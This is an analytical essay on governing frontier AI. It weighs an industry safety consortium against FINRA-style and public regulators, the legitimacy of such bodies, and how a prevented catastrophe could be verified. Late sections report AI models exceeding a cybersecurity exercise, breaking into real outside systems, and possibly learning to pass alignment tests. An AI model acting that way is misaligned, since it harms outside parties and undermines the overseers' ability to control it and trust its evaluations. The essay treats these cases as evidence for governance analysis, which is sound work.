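The body's money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by law, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. This is another check on self-interest, though a weaker one for Google, which both sells computing power and develops models.

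Demis Hassabis's proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, leaves more open. He wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not ask for an independent majority. His standards body would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor, because incumbents would want to draw the boundary to suit themselves. Hassabis also suggests that the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This is a much larger power than testing and would need a clearer mandate.

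In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a different approach, in which developers choose whether to take part. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, each of which would publish safety standards and annually audit the developers it certifies. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

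Competition could tempt developers to pick the most lenient body. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection. A careful company would then have reason to avoid a lax body, since another member's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

| | Thomas | Hassabis | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A board with an independent majority | A board that includes independent experts | Several private bodies, each independent of industry |
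| Who controls the rules | The supervisor approves each one | The standards body, under federal oversight | Each private body; the commission licenses the body |
| Check on decisions | Appeal to the board, the supervisor and the courts | Federal oversight, with no stated appeal | The commission can investigate a body and revoke its licence |
| Funding | A levy on suppliers of computing power | Mostly industry | Bodies compete for developers, partly on cost |
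| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, then required for the US market | Voluntary |

Ball's scheme needs the least authority over developers, because a developer that refuses certification can still release its model. For the same reason, the scheme could not stop a dangerous release. A patient harmed when a hacker misused a certified model would usually lose the right to sue its developer, even though the patient never opted into the scheme. Only a legislature could trade away that right on the patient's behalf, so even a voluntary scheme depends on input legitimacy.

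### Capture by the largest developers

The obvious worry is that the companies would control their own regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the idea, points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, whereas an AI body might start with a handful. Three or four developers could easily settle a rule among themselves, while no single broker can dominate thousands of others.

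Industry funding can also lead to capture. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the funding of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. The public governors' majority is so thin that two members with such conflicts would be enough to cause this.

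Thomas replies that developers want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule costs some companies more than others and so some company always gains from enforcing it. This is plausible when a rule hurts one firm, but not when every firm finds it expensive. In that case, the best protection is the supervisor's power to write the rule itself. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund the safety standards entirely from outside the industry, while companies paid for shared testing equipment. This would remove the developers' financial hold over the standards, but it would require another source of funding.

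### What the Constitution allows

American courts have long worried about capture, and under the private nondelegation doctrine the government may not give a private party governmental power without supervising its use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that based binding wages and hours on agreements between the largest producers and mine workers, because it let companies regulate their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld a scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

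The test is easy to pass formally. In 2025 the Court upheld a telecommunications fund in which a private company does the calculations and a federal agency sets the charge. The Court said it was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency that approved everything an AI body proposed might therefore satisfy the test. But its approval would give the body little input legitimacy, because nobody answerable to voters would have judged the rules.

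The doctrine hardly affects SAFA as planned, since the government has given it no power. SAFA might have a different legal problem if its members agreed to hold models back, because competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety.

FINRA has so far survived legal challenges, with one significant change. It tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the expulsion could not take effect before the SEC could review it. FINRA then changed its rules. In April 2026, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, a district judge dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. She held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, and that her court had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury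 trial.

Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes a March ruling in which another appeals court rejected a challenge because the plaintiff had raised his constitutional arguments too late, but suggested that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. One judge also asked whether self-regulation can still be defended on the ground that brokers chose to join, now that they have no choice. Brokers filed a broader suit in Delaware on 1 April.

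Some critics think no amount of SEC review would make FINRA constitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials wield executive power, so the Constitution requires the government to appoint them as it appoints federal officers, and that an AI version would have the same defect. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, makes the same argument about the directors of any private entity to which Congress gives government power. The judge in Alpine's case rejected this argument, though an appeals judge had earlier found it likely to succeed.

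The legal dispute that matters most for AI is about horse racing, where Congress authorised a private authority to police doping under the Federal Trade Commission. The authority's penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the commission pauses them. One appeals court found this arrangement unconstitutional because the authority, not the commission, was in charge of enforcement. Another accepted it because the commission could review the penalties and tighten its control over the authority. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending on 8 September. If the first court's view prevails, Congress could not safely let a private AI body block a release on its own, even for a few days.

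### The price of control

According to the Cato Institute, a loosely supervised private body can use public power without answering for it, but tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. FINRA's history supports this. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government held its power in reserve and hoped never to use it. In 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in the private bodies' performance, Congress gave the SEC much wider powers to review and change their rules. The private bodies still did most of the daily work, but under increasing direction from the SEC.

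If the government is going to make the hard decisions anyway, it could make all of them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Thomas grants that Congress could in theory give a public regulator every advantage of a self-regulatory organization. But he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million a year, the salary he uses as a benchmark for good AI engineers.

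Cato proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each testing for different dangers under an agency that knows the field. Only a federal agency could block a model or fine a developer, unless it first promptly reviewed a private body's decision to do so. Fixed deadlines would limit the delay. If testing and agency review took thirty days each, they would use between a sixth and a third of the lead Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have, which seems a tolerable delay for a decision backed by public authority.

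The courts' reasoning about Alpine suggests which decisions the agency should spend that time on. The law blog Notice & Comment explains that the judges treated immediate expulsion differently from other penalties because it would put the firm out of business, which later review could not reverse. The judges were protecting a company, but publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse for everyone else. By the same logic, the agency should review a decision to clear such a release before the decision takes effect. A short hold could often take effect first and be reviewed later, if the courts allow it.

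### A supervisor with an agenda

Supervision helps only if the supervisor cares about the public's safety. An administration might want American companies to move fast, or might single out a developer it dislikes for harsher treatment. This risk grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down most of the legal limits protecting federal regulators' independence (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). The president can now remove the heads of such agencies at will.

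Thomas responds by making the private body itself independent. Only the board could remove a governor, governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and courts could review the supervisor's edits to the rules. These protections would make it harder for a president to pack the board or dictate a rule. They would do less to stop a supervisor that favoured speed from approving weak rules.

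These protections also work against the argument for having a supervisor at all. Voters elect the president, so presidential control connects an agency to them, and every protection against the president weakens that connection. A defender can answer that the board would be carrying out a law that Congress passed openly, which serves voters better than a president's current preferences. This is a good answer if the law is specific, but if Congress only tells the board to prevent catastrophe, the governors will decide for themselves what that means. The protections also may not survive if Morgan is right about appointments, since he holds that presidents can remove such officers at will.

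### How far authority can travel

In Thomas's design, voters choose a Congress and a president, who create and direct a supervisor. The supervisor oversees a board, which employs the staff who test a model. This chain can have any number of steps as long as the people at each step can tell those below what to do, find out whether they did it, and reverse the result.

The chain of authority from voters to the private body is weak at both ends. AI ranks low among voters' concerns, so Congress learns little from elections about how much risk people will accept. A supervisor that cannot repeat the body's tests must trust the staff's account of the results. If the law also lets the body set the acceptable level of risk, voters have authorised it to exist but have no real part in its decisions.

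Congress could strengthen the first link by setting the acceptable level of risk and leaving the private body to measure it. The Washington Examiner piece calls this division delegating "expertise, not sovereignty", and proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Five years is a long time in AI, but a renewal vote would at least make Congress review the body's record. The last link needs a supervisor with enough staff and computing power to rerun some of the body's tests.

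None of this gives people abroad a say. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote, and compares them to foreign companies that list their shares in New York. The comparison is fair for a company that chooses to enter the American market, but it does not cover a patient in Nairobi whose hospital is attacked with an American model, because the patient made no such choice.

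Google has suggested that, in the long run, each country should test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals. That would suit the few countries with frontier developers, but the rest would have no models to test and would depend on approvals they had no part in. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, which would be better but would still leave out most of the world.

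The American government can authorise a body to hold back American models and control what is sold in the United States, but it cannot consent to a danger on behalf of people it does not represent.

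## Can good results make up for missing participation?

If an American consortium held back a model that attackers would have used against that patient's hospital in Nairobi, her lack of a vote would matter little on the output view. Defenders of the other three views would still ask whether she had a say, could have challenged the decision, or was represented by a government that took part in it.

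### Schmidt's trade-off

Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that input and output legitimacy can trade off against each other. Good policy may make up for weak participation, and extensive participation may legitimate a policy that does not work. Schmidt adds that good process cannot make up for failings in either, although bad process can discredit both, as it did in the Santer scandal.

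She suggests cautiously that weak participation "may be seen to be offset" by good policy, and asks in passing whether the two can be separated. She concludes that effective performance and accountable procedures are necessary but not sufficient for democratic legitimacy, because "democratic" refers mainly to politics. Her trade-off is therefore easier to defend as an account of what people will accept than of who has a right to decide.

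In her 2010 paper, Schmidt argued that improving one of the standards could strengthen the others. At a hearing, for instance, hospital engineers might gain a say and also tell testers which old equipment to check.

### Outweighing a vote without replacing it

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue that people care little about democratic procedures as long as things go well, a view known as stealth democracy. If they are right, few people would demand a say in the decisions of a consortium with a good record.

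Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018), in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, tested this view on 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Respondents imagined that their region was building an underground line, and three times chose which of two commissions should run the project. The commissions' members were directly elected, delegates of local governments or independent experts. The commissions made public either all documents and negotiations or only the final decisions. They also differed in how far they overspent and how much authority they had. The researchers varied these features at random, in what is called a conjoint experiment, to measure how much each one affected respondents' choices.

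Results affected choices most. People were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. They also preferred elected members and open files, but less strongly. On average, they would therefore choose experts who kept roughly to the budget over elected members who far exceeded it, which is the trade-off Schmidt describes.

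But people wanted elections and openness about as much from a thrifty commission as from a wasteful one. Good performance could outweigh the lack of a vote, though people still counted that lack as a drawback. Similarly, the public might prefer a consortium with an excellent record to a worse alternative and still wish for a body with the same record that answered to voters.

*The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, the journal article on the same experiment, reports that respondents cared more about who sat on a commission if it could act without local governments' approval, but did not care more about how open its process was. This suggests that a body with the power to block releases would face more pressure for representation than one that only published test results, and that publishing more documents would not relieve that pressure.

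"Good results" can mean policies that a person wants or, by Scharpf's standard, policies that serve the common interest. Werner and Snagovsky's *Do voters support democracy at all costs?* concerns the first meaning. It reports a conjoint experiment in Australia and the United Kingdom on whether voters tolerate breaches of democratic norms by a potential leader who shares their policy views. Voters valued both democracy and policy, but were prepared to forgo democratic governance. A start-up might similarly accept an unelected body that cleared every model, but its acceptance would not show that the body served anyone else.

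Schmidt's claim that good process cannot compensate for poor results is probably too strong as a description of public opinion. Researchers ran three survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 respondents each, on international cooperation against air pollution. The prospect of good or bad outcomes hardly changed what people thought of the process. However, people were less tolerant of poor outcomes when the process was also poor, so a good process seems to make them somewhat more patient with disappointing results. "Process" covered both how countries establish an agreement and how they carry it out, so the finding does not separate the effect of throughput from that of participation.

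The pattern also varies by field. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* warns against tracing legitimacy to any single quality of an institution. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that information about procedure and information about performance both affected people's confidence in economic governance, but neither affected their confidence in the United Nations climate convention. One suggested explanation is that people trust the convention simply because it deals with climate change. People might likewise trust a body meant to prevent AI catastrophes because of its mission, and we could then learn little from its popularity about its results or its process.

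### Who people want to govern AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave similar choices to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose nine times between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

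The proposal's aim mattered most, with people choosing safety proposals 12 points more often than innovation proposals. This preference was about four times as large as their 3-point preference for governments over technology firms. The preferences did not significantly affect one another, so we can roughly add them. People would choose a safety proposal from technology firms about 9 points more often than an innovation proposal from a government (12 − 3), but would prefer a safety proposal from a government to either.

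The experiment gives an industry body less support than it seems to, because "safety" was an aim that any company can declare, not an achieved result. The experiment also did not cover releasing models, and the preference for government was clear in policing and war but not in the workplace.

Opposition to private rule-makers varies by country. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in 21 countries in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where states are less able to govern complex technology. If so, the Brazilian result may reflect doubts about the government more than trust in the firms.

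They also found that respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation, and more about government authority, than others did. The people most likely to negotiate the rules may therefore have different priorities from the people those rules affect.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports another experiment, from the summer of 2022, in which 1,205 Germans judged a process for choosing wind turbine sites. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI system did, using data that included how well local people would accept them. A public authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated the council version 0.23 points higher on participation on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference in their ratings of process or results. The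 gap is small, but it suggests that people do not regard data about their opinions as a full substitute for a chance to speak. They may see a developer's polls about releases the same way.

Half the respondents also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon. The warning made security seem more relevant to the decision but had no significant effect on any measure of legitimacy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people stop wanting a say in an emergency, because Russia had invaded Ukraine months earlier and even respondents who did not read the warning saw some threat to security.

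### Results that people cannot see

Each description of a commission in the underground experiment stated the overspend, so people knew the results they were judging. Nobody can give the public a similar figure for the attacks prevented by holding back a model. The 20-point effect shows how much people value results they know, and we should not assume that they would give the same credit for results they have to take on trust.

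An earlier experiment by two of the researchers behind the wind turbine study suggests that people may judge results partly by who produced them. They showed 572 people the same division of the European Union's budget. Some read that politicians had decided it, some that an AI system had, and some that politicians had passed an AI system's proposal. When the AI system decided alone, people rated the budget about a third of a point less favourably on a five-point scale than when politicians did, and expected it to achieve less. The sample was not representative, and the experiment tested decisions by an AI system rather than a consortium.

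If so, a consortium cannot count on good results to make up for missing participation, because people who distrust the companies may also doubt the results. Its record would help most if outsiders vouched for it. The demand for a say, by contrast, probably does carry over to release decisions, since it did not depend on how well the commissions performed.

### The euro crisis and the meaning of success

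Even if people accept good results in place of participation, the exchange may not be right. The euro crisis is a case in which unelected institutions claimed to have averted a collapse. From 2010, Greece and several other euro countries could no longer borrow at rates they could afford. The rest of the euro countries and the IMF lent them money on condition that they cut spending and changed their economic policies. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro would break up, Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. The ECB then announced a programme to buy troubled governments' bonds. Those governments' borrowing costs fell, although the ECB never bought a bond under the programme.

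Scharpf had once defended the Union mostly on its results, but in work including *Political Legitimacy in a Non-optimal Currency Area* (2014), he argued that the rescue met neither the input nor the output standard. Countries that adopted the euro had given up control of their interest and exchange rates. The rescue then gave European officials and creditor governments power over their budgets and wages. Greek voters could replace their own government but not the people who set the rescue's terms, and the results for them were bad, with unemployment passing 27% in 2013.

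The ECB argued that it had acted within its mandate. Member states had ratified the treaty that made it independent and told it to keep prices stable. Fear of a euro break-up was driving up borrowing costs in southern Europe whatever rate the bank set, and the bank said it had to remove that fear for its monetary policy to work there. The European Court of Justice accepted in 2015 that the bond programme was within the bank's powers. The bank also considers itself accountable to the European Parliament, where it explains its actions and hears members' concerns, though Schmidt points out that its mandate does not require it to listen.

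So even the ECB appealed to more than its results. It claimed to have done well at a task that elected governments had given it, which SAFA, as planned, could not claim.

The two sides also measured success differently. The rescue succeeded if the goal was to keep the euro together, but it looks much worse if the goal was to protect jobs and incomes in every member country. Schmidt describes a similar conflict in which the European Commission could not have satisfied both sides. Southern countries attacked it for applying budget rules too rigidly between 2010 and 2012, and northern countries later attacked it for not enforcing them rigorously enough.

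A consortium that chose its own goal would also be deciding how to judge its own success. It might count the dangerous models it stopped, while a hospital counted the flaws left unrepaired and a small developer counted the months it lost. Participation is therefore needed in setting the goal, and a good record of meeting that goal cannot replace it.

Even if everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, the decision may still need a vote because people can disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it. Few people wanted the euro to collapse, but they disagreed about who should pay to save it. Holding back a model also burdens some people more than others.

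The crisis also supports Schmidt's point about bad process. Officials gradually interpreted the budget rules more flexibly while denying it. She thinks the flexibility improved economic results, but that the denials made officials look incompetent or stubborn and helped populists who said that politicians lie. The Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker later admitted the flexibility and set rules for it, which improved perceptions of its process. A consortium that secretly bent its criteria to release a useful model could likewise damage its reputation, even if the model proved safe.

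Some kinds of secrecy are worse than others. Schmidt borrows a distinction from the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen between secrecy that manages a crisis and secrecy that exploits it. Her example of exploitation is the talks over Greek loans, where meeting in private let creditor countries' ministers extract more from Greece than they could have in public. For a consortium, hiding an unrepaired software flaw would be defensive, but hiding which members voted to stop a rival's model would mainly protect those members.

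### Private bodies and the two standards

The ECB is a public institution, but *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) applies the two standards to private schemes in which companies and civil society groups write rules together, usually because governments cannot or will not. One such scheme is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. The paper proposes four criteria for input legitimacy and three for output legitimacy, and SAFA does not yet clearly meet any of them.

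| Criterion | What it asks | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (input) | Do the people affected take part? | Three developers; wider membership undecided |
| Procedural fairness (input) | Does the process offset differences in power? | No decision rules published |
| Consensual orientation (input) | Do participants seek agreement across their interests? | Too early to judge |
| Transparency (input) | Can outsiders see the structure, decisions and results? | No charter published |
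| Coverage (output) | How many of the relevant companies follow the rules? | Meta and many developers of open models expected to be left out at first |
| Efficacy (output) | Do the rules address the problem? | Standards planned, none published |
| Enforcement (output) | Does anyone check compliance and act on breaches? | Undecided |

Schmidt would count procedural fairness and transparency as throughput, but Mena and Palazzo list them under input. By their criteria, a consortium could improve its input legitimacy just by publishing its minutes. Steffek complained about this kind of blurred boundary. When a private body claims input legitimacy, we should check whether the claim rests on inclusion.

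The output criteria are useful because outsiders can check coverage and enforcement without knowing whether a catastrophe would have happened. In the earlier example of five developers, a voting group of three still left a 21% chance that a dangerous skill would get out. Low coverage can therefore show that a body cannot prevent much, while high coverage would show only that it could have made a difference.

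### Which exchanges the evidence supports

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that many people who know the results will accept less participation in return for better ones, though they still want a say. Participation seems to make up for bad results less well, at least in the underground experiment, where overspending affected people's judgments more than elections did. There is weaker evidence that a good process also makes people somewhat more tolerant of bad results. None of these experiments tested a private body that withholds AI models, so they are a rough guide to how people would react to one.

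Whether good results can make up for missing participation depends on who set the goal. If a legislature had set the acceptable level of risk, the people it represents would have good reason to let a consortium that tests accurately apply that level without a vote on each model. If the consortium had set the level itself, better testing would not make up for the public's lack of say in it.

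## How anyone could know that a catastrophe was prevented

A legislature that set the acceptable level of risk would still have to find out whether the consortium kept to it. Suppose SAFA opens, its members hold back two models, and a year passes without a catastrophe. Holding the models back may have prevented one, or the models may never have been dangerous. It is also possible that the danger was real, SAFA did nothing to reduce it, and a catastrophe was avoided by luck. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with all three explanations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the members had released both models.

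The problem is most serious for the output view. People who put participation, process or public supervision first can judge a body on those without waiting for its results, and they can cite the difficulty of measuring results as an argument for their own standards.

### What ten quiet years are worth

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) explains Bayes's theorem, the rule for learning from such evidence. An observation should shift our confidence towards the hypotheses under which it was likely, in proportion to how likely it was under each. A quiet year is likely under all three stories, so it shifts our confidence very little.

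Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2% without an effective body and 1% with one, and we start at even odds that the body is effective. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 99% if the body is effective and 98% if it isn't, so each such year multiplies the odds that it is effective by 99/98, or about 1.01. After ten such years, the odds are about 1.11 to 1, a probability of 53%. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 290 years without a catastrophe.

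A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. It is twice as likely if the body is ineffective, so it would lower the probability that the body is effective from 50% to 33%. It would then take 68 years without a catastrophe to bring that probability back to 50%.

Even if a body removed the risk completely, reaching 95% confidence would take about 146 quiet years, because most years would have been quiet without it. Evidence builds up faster when the danger is common. If the yearly risk were 20% without an effective body and 10% with one, 25 quiet years would be enough. A track record is therefore a reasonable way to judge a body that prevents frequent, moderate harm, but not one meant to prevent rare disasters.

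The calculation so far assumes that the danger is real. Suppose instead that we give equal weight to three possibilities: an effective body that halves a 2% annual risk, an ineffective body facing the same risk, and no danger at all. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the body is effective is still 33%. Such a period is more likely with an effective body than with an ineffective one, but it is more likely still if there is no danger. After a hundred such years, that probability has fallen to 24% and the probability of no danger has risen to 67%, so a long enough record without a catastrophe would suggest that the body had nothing to prevent.

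Counting releases instead of years gives a similar result. Suppose a consortium approves 30 releases and none leads to a catastrophe. If the risk were 9.5% per release, the chance of getting through all 30 would be 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore rule out risks above about 9.5% per release at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a medical model, the decision could depend on whether the risk was 1 or 2 in 10,000, and lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such releases.

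The formula assumes that every release carries the same risk. New models can do things that older ones could not, so 30 releases without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about the next one than these figures suggest.

### Nobody left to keep the record

The worst failures raise a further problem. Geologists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by dating craters, but no geologist could ever date the crater of an impact that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. ("Anthropic" here means having to do with observers, and the paper has no connection with the company.)

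In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life survives one eruption in ten. Survivors studying the rocks should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11, because histories with many eruptions mostly end in extinction. The true rate would be 5.5 times the observed one.

Teruji Thomas replies that the survivors have overlooked the evidence of their own survival. If eruptions were that frequent and that deadly, life would have a 55% chance of surviving each period, and only about six chances in a million of surviving 20. Survivors should therefore doubt that eruptions are so common. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide. He imagines a Martian who would have been alive to record the end of life on Earth. She has the same geological evidence as the people on Earth, so she should reach the same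 estimate.

His argument is convincing, but it gives an industry body little support. If he is right, a decade without human extinction is ordinary evidence that justifies an update about as large as the move from 50% to 53%. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the evidence may be even weaker. Survival is also evidence that the risk is low, but it doesn't show whether a consortium lowered it.

Ordinary survivor bias can also distort comparisons between regulatory bodies. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this shows little about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already survived. Someone who judges industry self-regulation by the bodies still operating makes the same mistake if disasters or scandals closed the others. A better method would be to list the bodies when they start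 and follow all of them.

### A needless hold looks like a success

A consortium can also make mistakes by being too cautious, and these are harder to see than mistaken releases.

| | The model was dangerous | The model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | People see the attacks | People see the benefits |
| **Held back** | People see nothing happen | People see nothing happen |

Patients know that something went wrong if a consortium wrongly clears a model and attackers use it against their hospital, but they never learn what they missed if the consortium wrongly holds back a model that would have improved their treatment. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language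 with almost no commercial market. No consortium is likely to object to such small models, but few people would have predicted these uses, and nobody could have listed them as losses if the tools had been unavailable.

A review can hold back more safe models than dangerous ones without anyone noticing. Suppose a consortium reviews 200 models, of which ten are dangerous. Its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, so it holds back nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones. It could then announce that it had stopped 28 dangerous models, and no later event would reveal that 19 of them were safe.

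Its members would also have a financial reason to believe the announcement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that AI models might become a commodity if cheap downloadable models stayed close enough to the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. They think this would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and planned to publish its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills.

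He may well be right about the danger. But the members of a consortium would gain from delaying such a model whether or not it was dangerous, and if it was safe, they could cite the absence of attacks as proof that the restriction had worked.

### METR's explanation for the quiet

One way to choose between the three stories is to ask why nothing went wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It gives several reasons, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. It matters which of these explains the absence of a catastrophe, because the safeguards deserve credit only if the models would have been dangerous without them.

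Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

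METR judged that no catastrophe had occurred mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. The period is little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a stronger model, and Anthropic is working to make its models stronger. A consortium that judged its safeguards by the same period could easily become overconfident.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers assessed misalignment, not misuse by attackers, so we cannot tell from their finding whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented any attacks.

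Safeguards against misuse cannot always fully explain why no catastrophe occurred. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and it led Anthropic to raise its past estimate of some chemical and biological risks. No catastrophe is known to have followed, but the missing filter could not have been what kept people from exploiting the gap during those months.

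Better access does not always settle such questions. METR wrote in its November assessment of Anthropic's research that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to pass the tests.

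### Forecasts, near misses and trials

A record without disasters is weak evidence that any were prevented, so a consortium needs evidence that it can collect without waiting for one. Forecasts are the easiest kind to collect, provided that forecasters write them down before the decision, with a probability and a date.

A forecast needs a date because nobody can show that a prediction of "soon" was wrong. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one set of benchmarks and forecast that open-weight models would catch up with the best closed models on 3 December 2026. He warned that this was only one measure, and that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. When that date came, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a related index and put the gap at 93 days, which fell between the zero gap Dborin had forecast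 and the average he had cited.

Before each vote, a consortium's members could record how likely they think serious misuse would be within six months of release. They could check these forecasts only for the models they release. Suppose they gave each of ten released models a 20% chance of serious misuse, and none occurred. If their forecasts were accurate, the chance of that result was only 11%. This would be modest evidence that the members exaggerate danger, and outsiders could then be more sceptical of their decisions to hold models back.

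Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. The incident shows that the danger was real, at least in that set-up.

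The number of known near misses depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Staff found a fourth break-in in transcripts the search had missed, which they noticed only while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A consortium that reported three incidents after the first search would have been sincere but wrong, so its reports should state how it searched as well as what it found.

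Near misses are better evidence of danger than of prevention. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons. Anthropic can observe that it blocked a request. To count that as a prevented attack, we would also have to know that the person intended an attack, could have done the rest of the work, and would not have got the same help from another model.

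Researchers can answer part of this by running trials with the withheld model, which still exists on the developer's servers. In an uplift trial, they give some volunteers the model and others only what the public already has, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. If they assign the volunteers at random, the second group's results show what the first group would probably have achieved without the model. Amodei mentioned "concerning results" from such trials in biology.

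A consortium could bias a trial by choosing a weak comparison. If the comparison group gets a search engine instead of the best open-weight model, the withheld model will look more dangerous than it is. Even a fair trial measures only what volunteers can do, not how many people want to cause harm or how quickly defenders would react.

### When anyone can download the same skill

Researchers may also be able to test outside the laboratory whether withholding an AI model prevented attacks. When a developer withholds a model, others often build something similar within months, and some of them publish the weights. If withholding the first model was preventing attacks, we would expect attacks to rise once anyone can download one with the same skill. This is an inference rather than an established method. The Y2K date bug allowed no such test, because nobody could rerun 1 January 2000 to see what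 it would have done to unrepaired computers.

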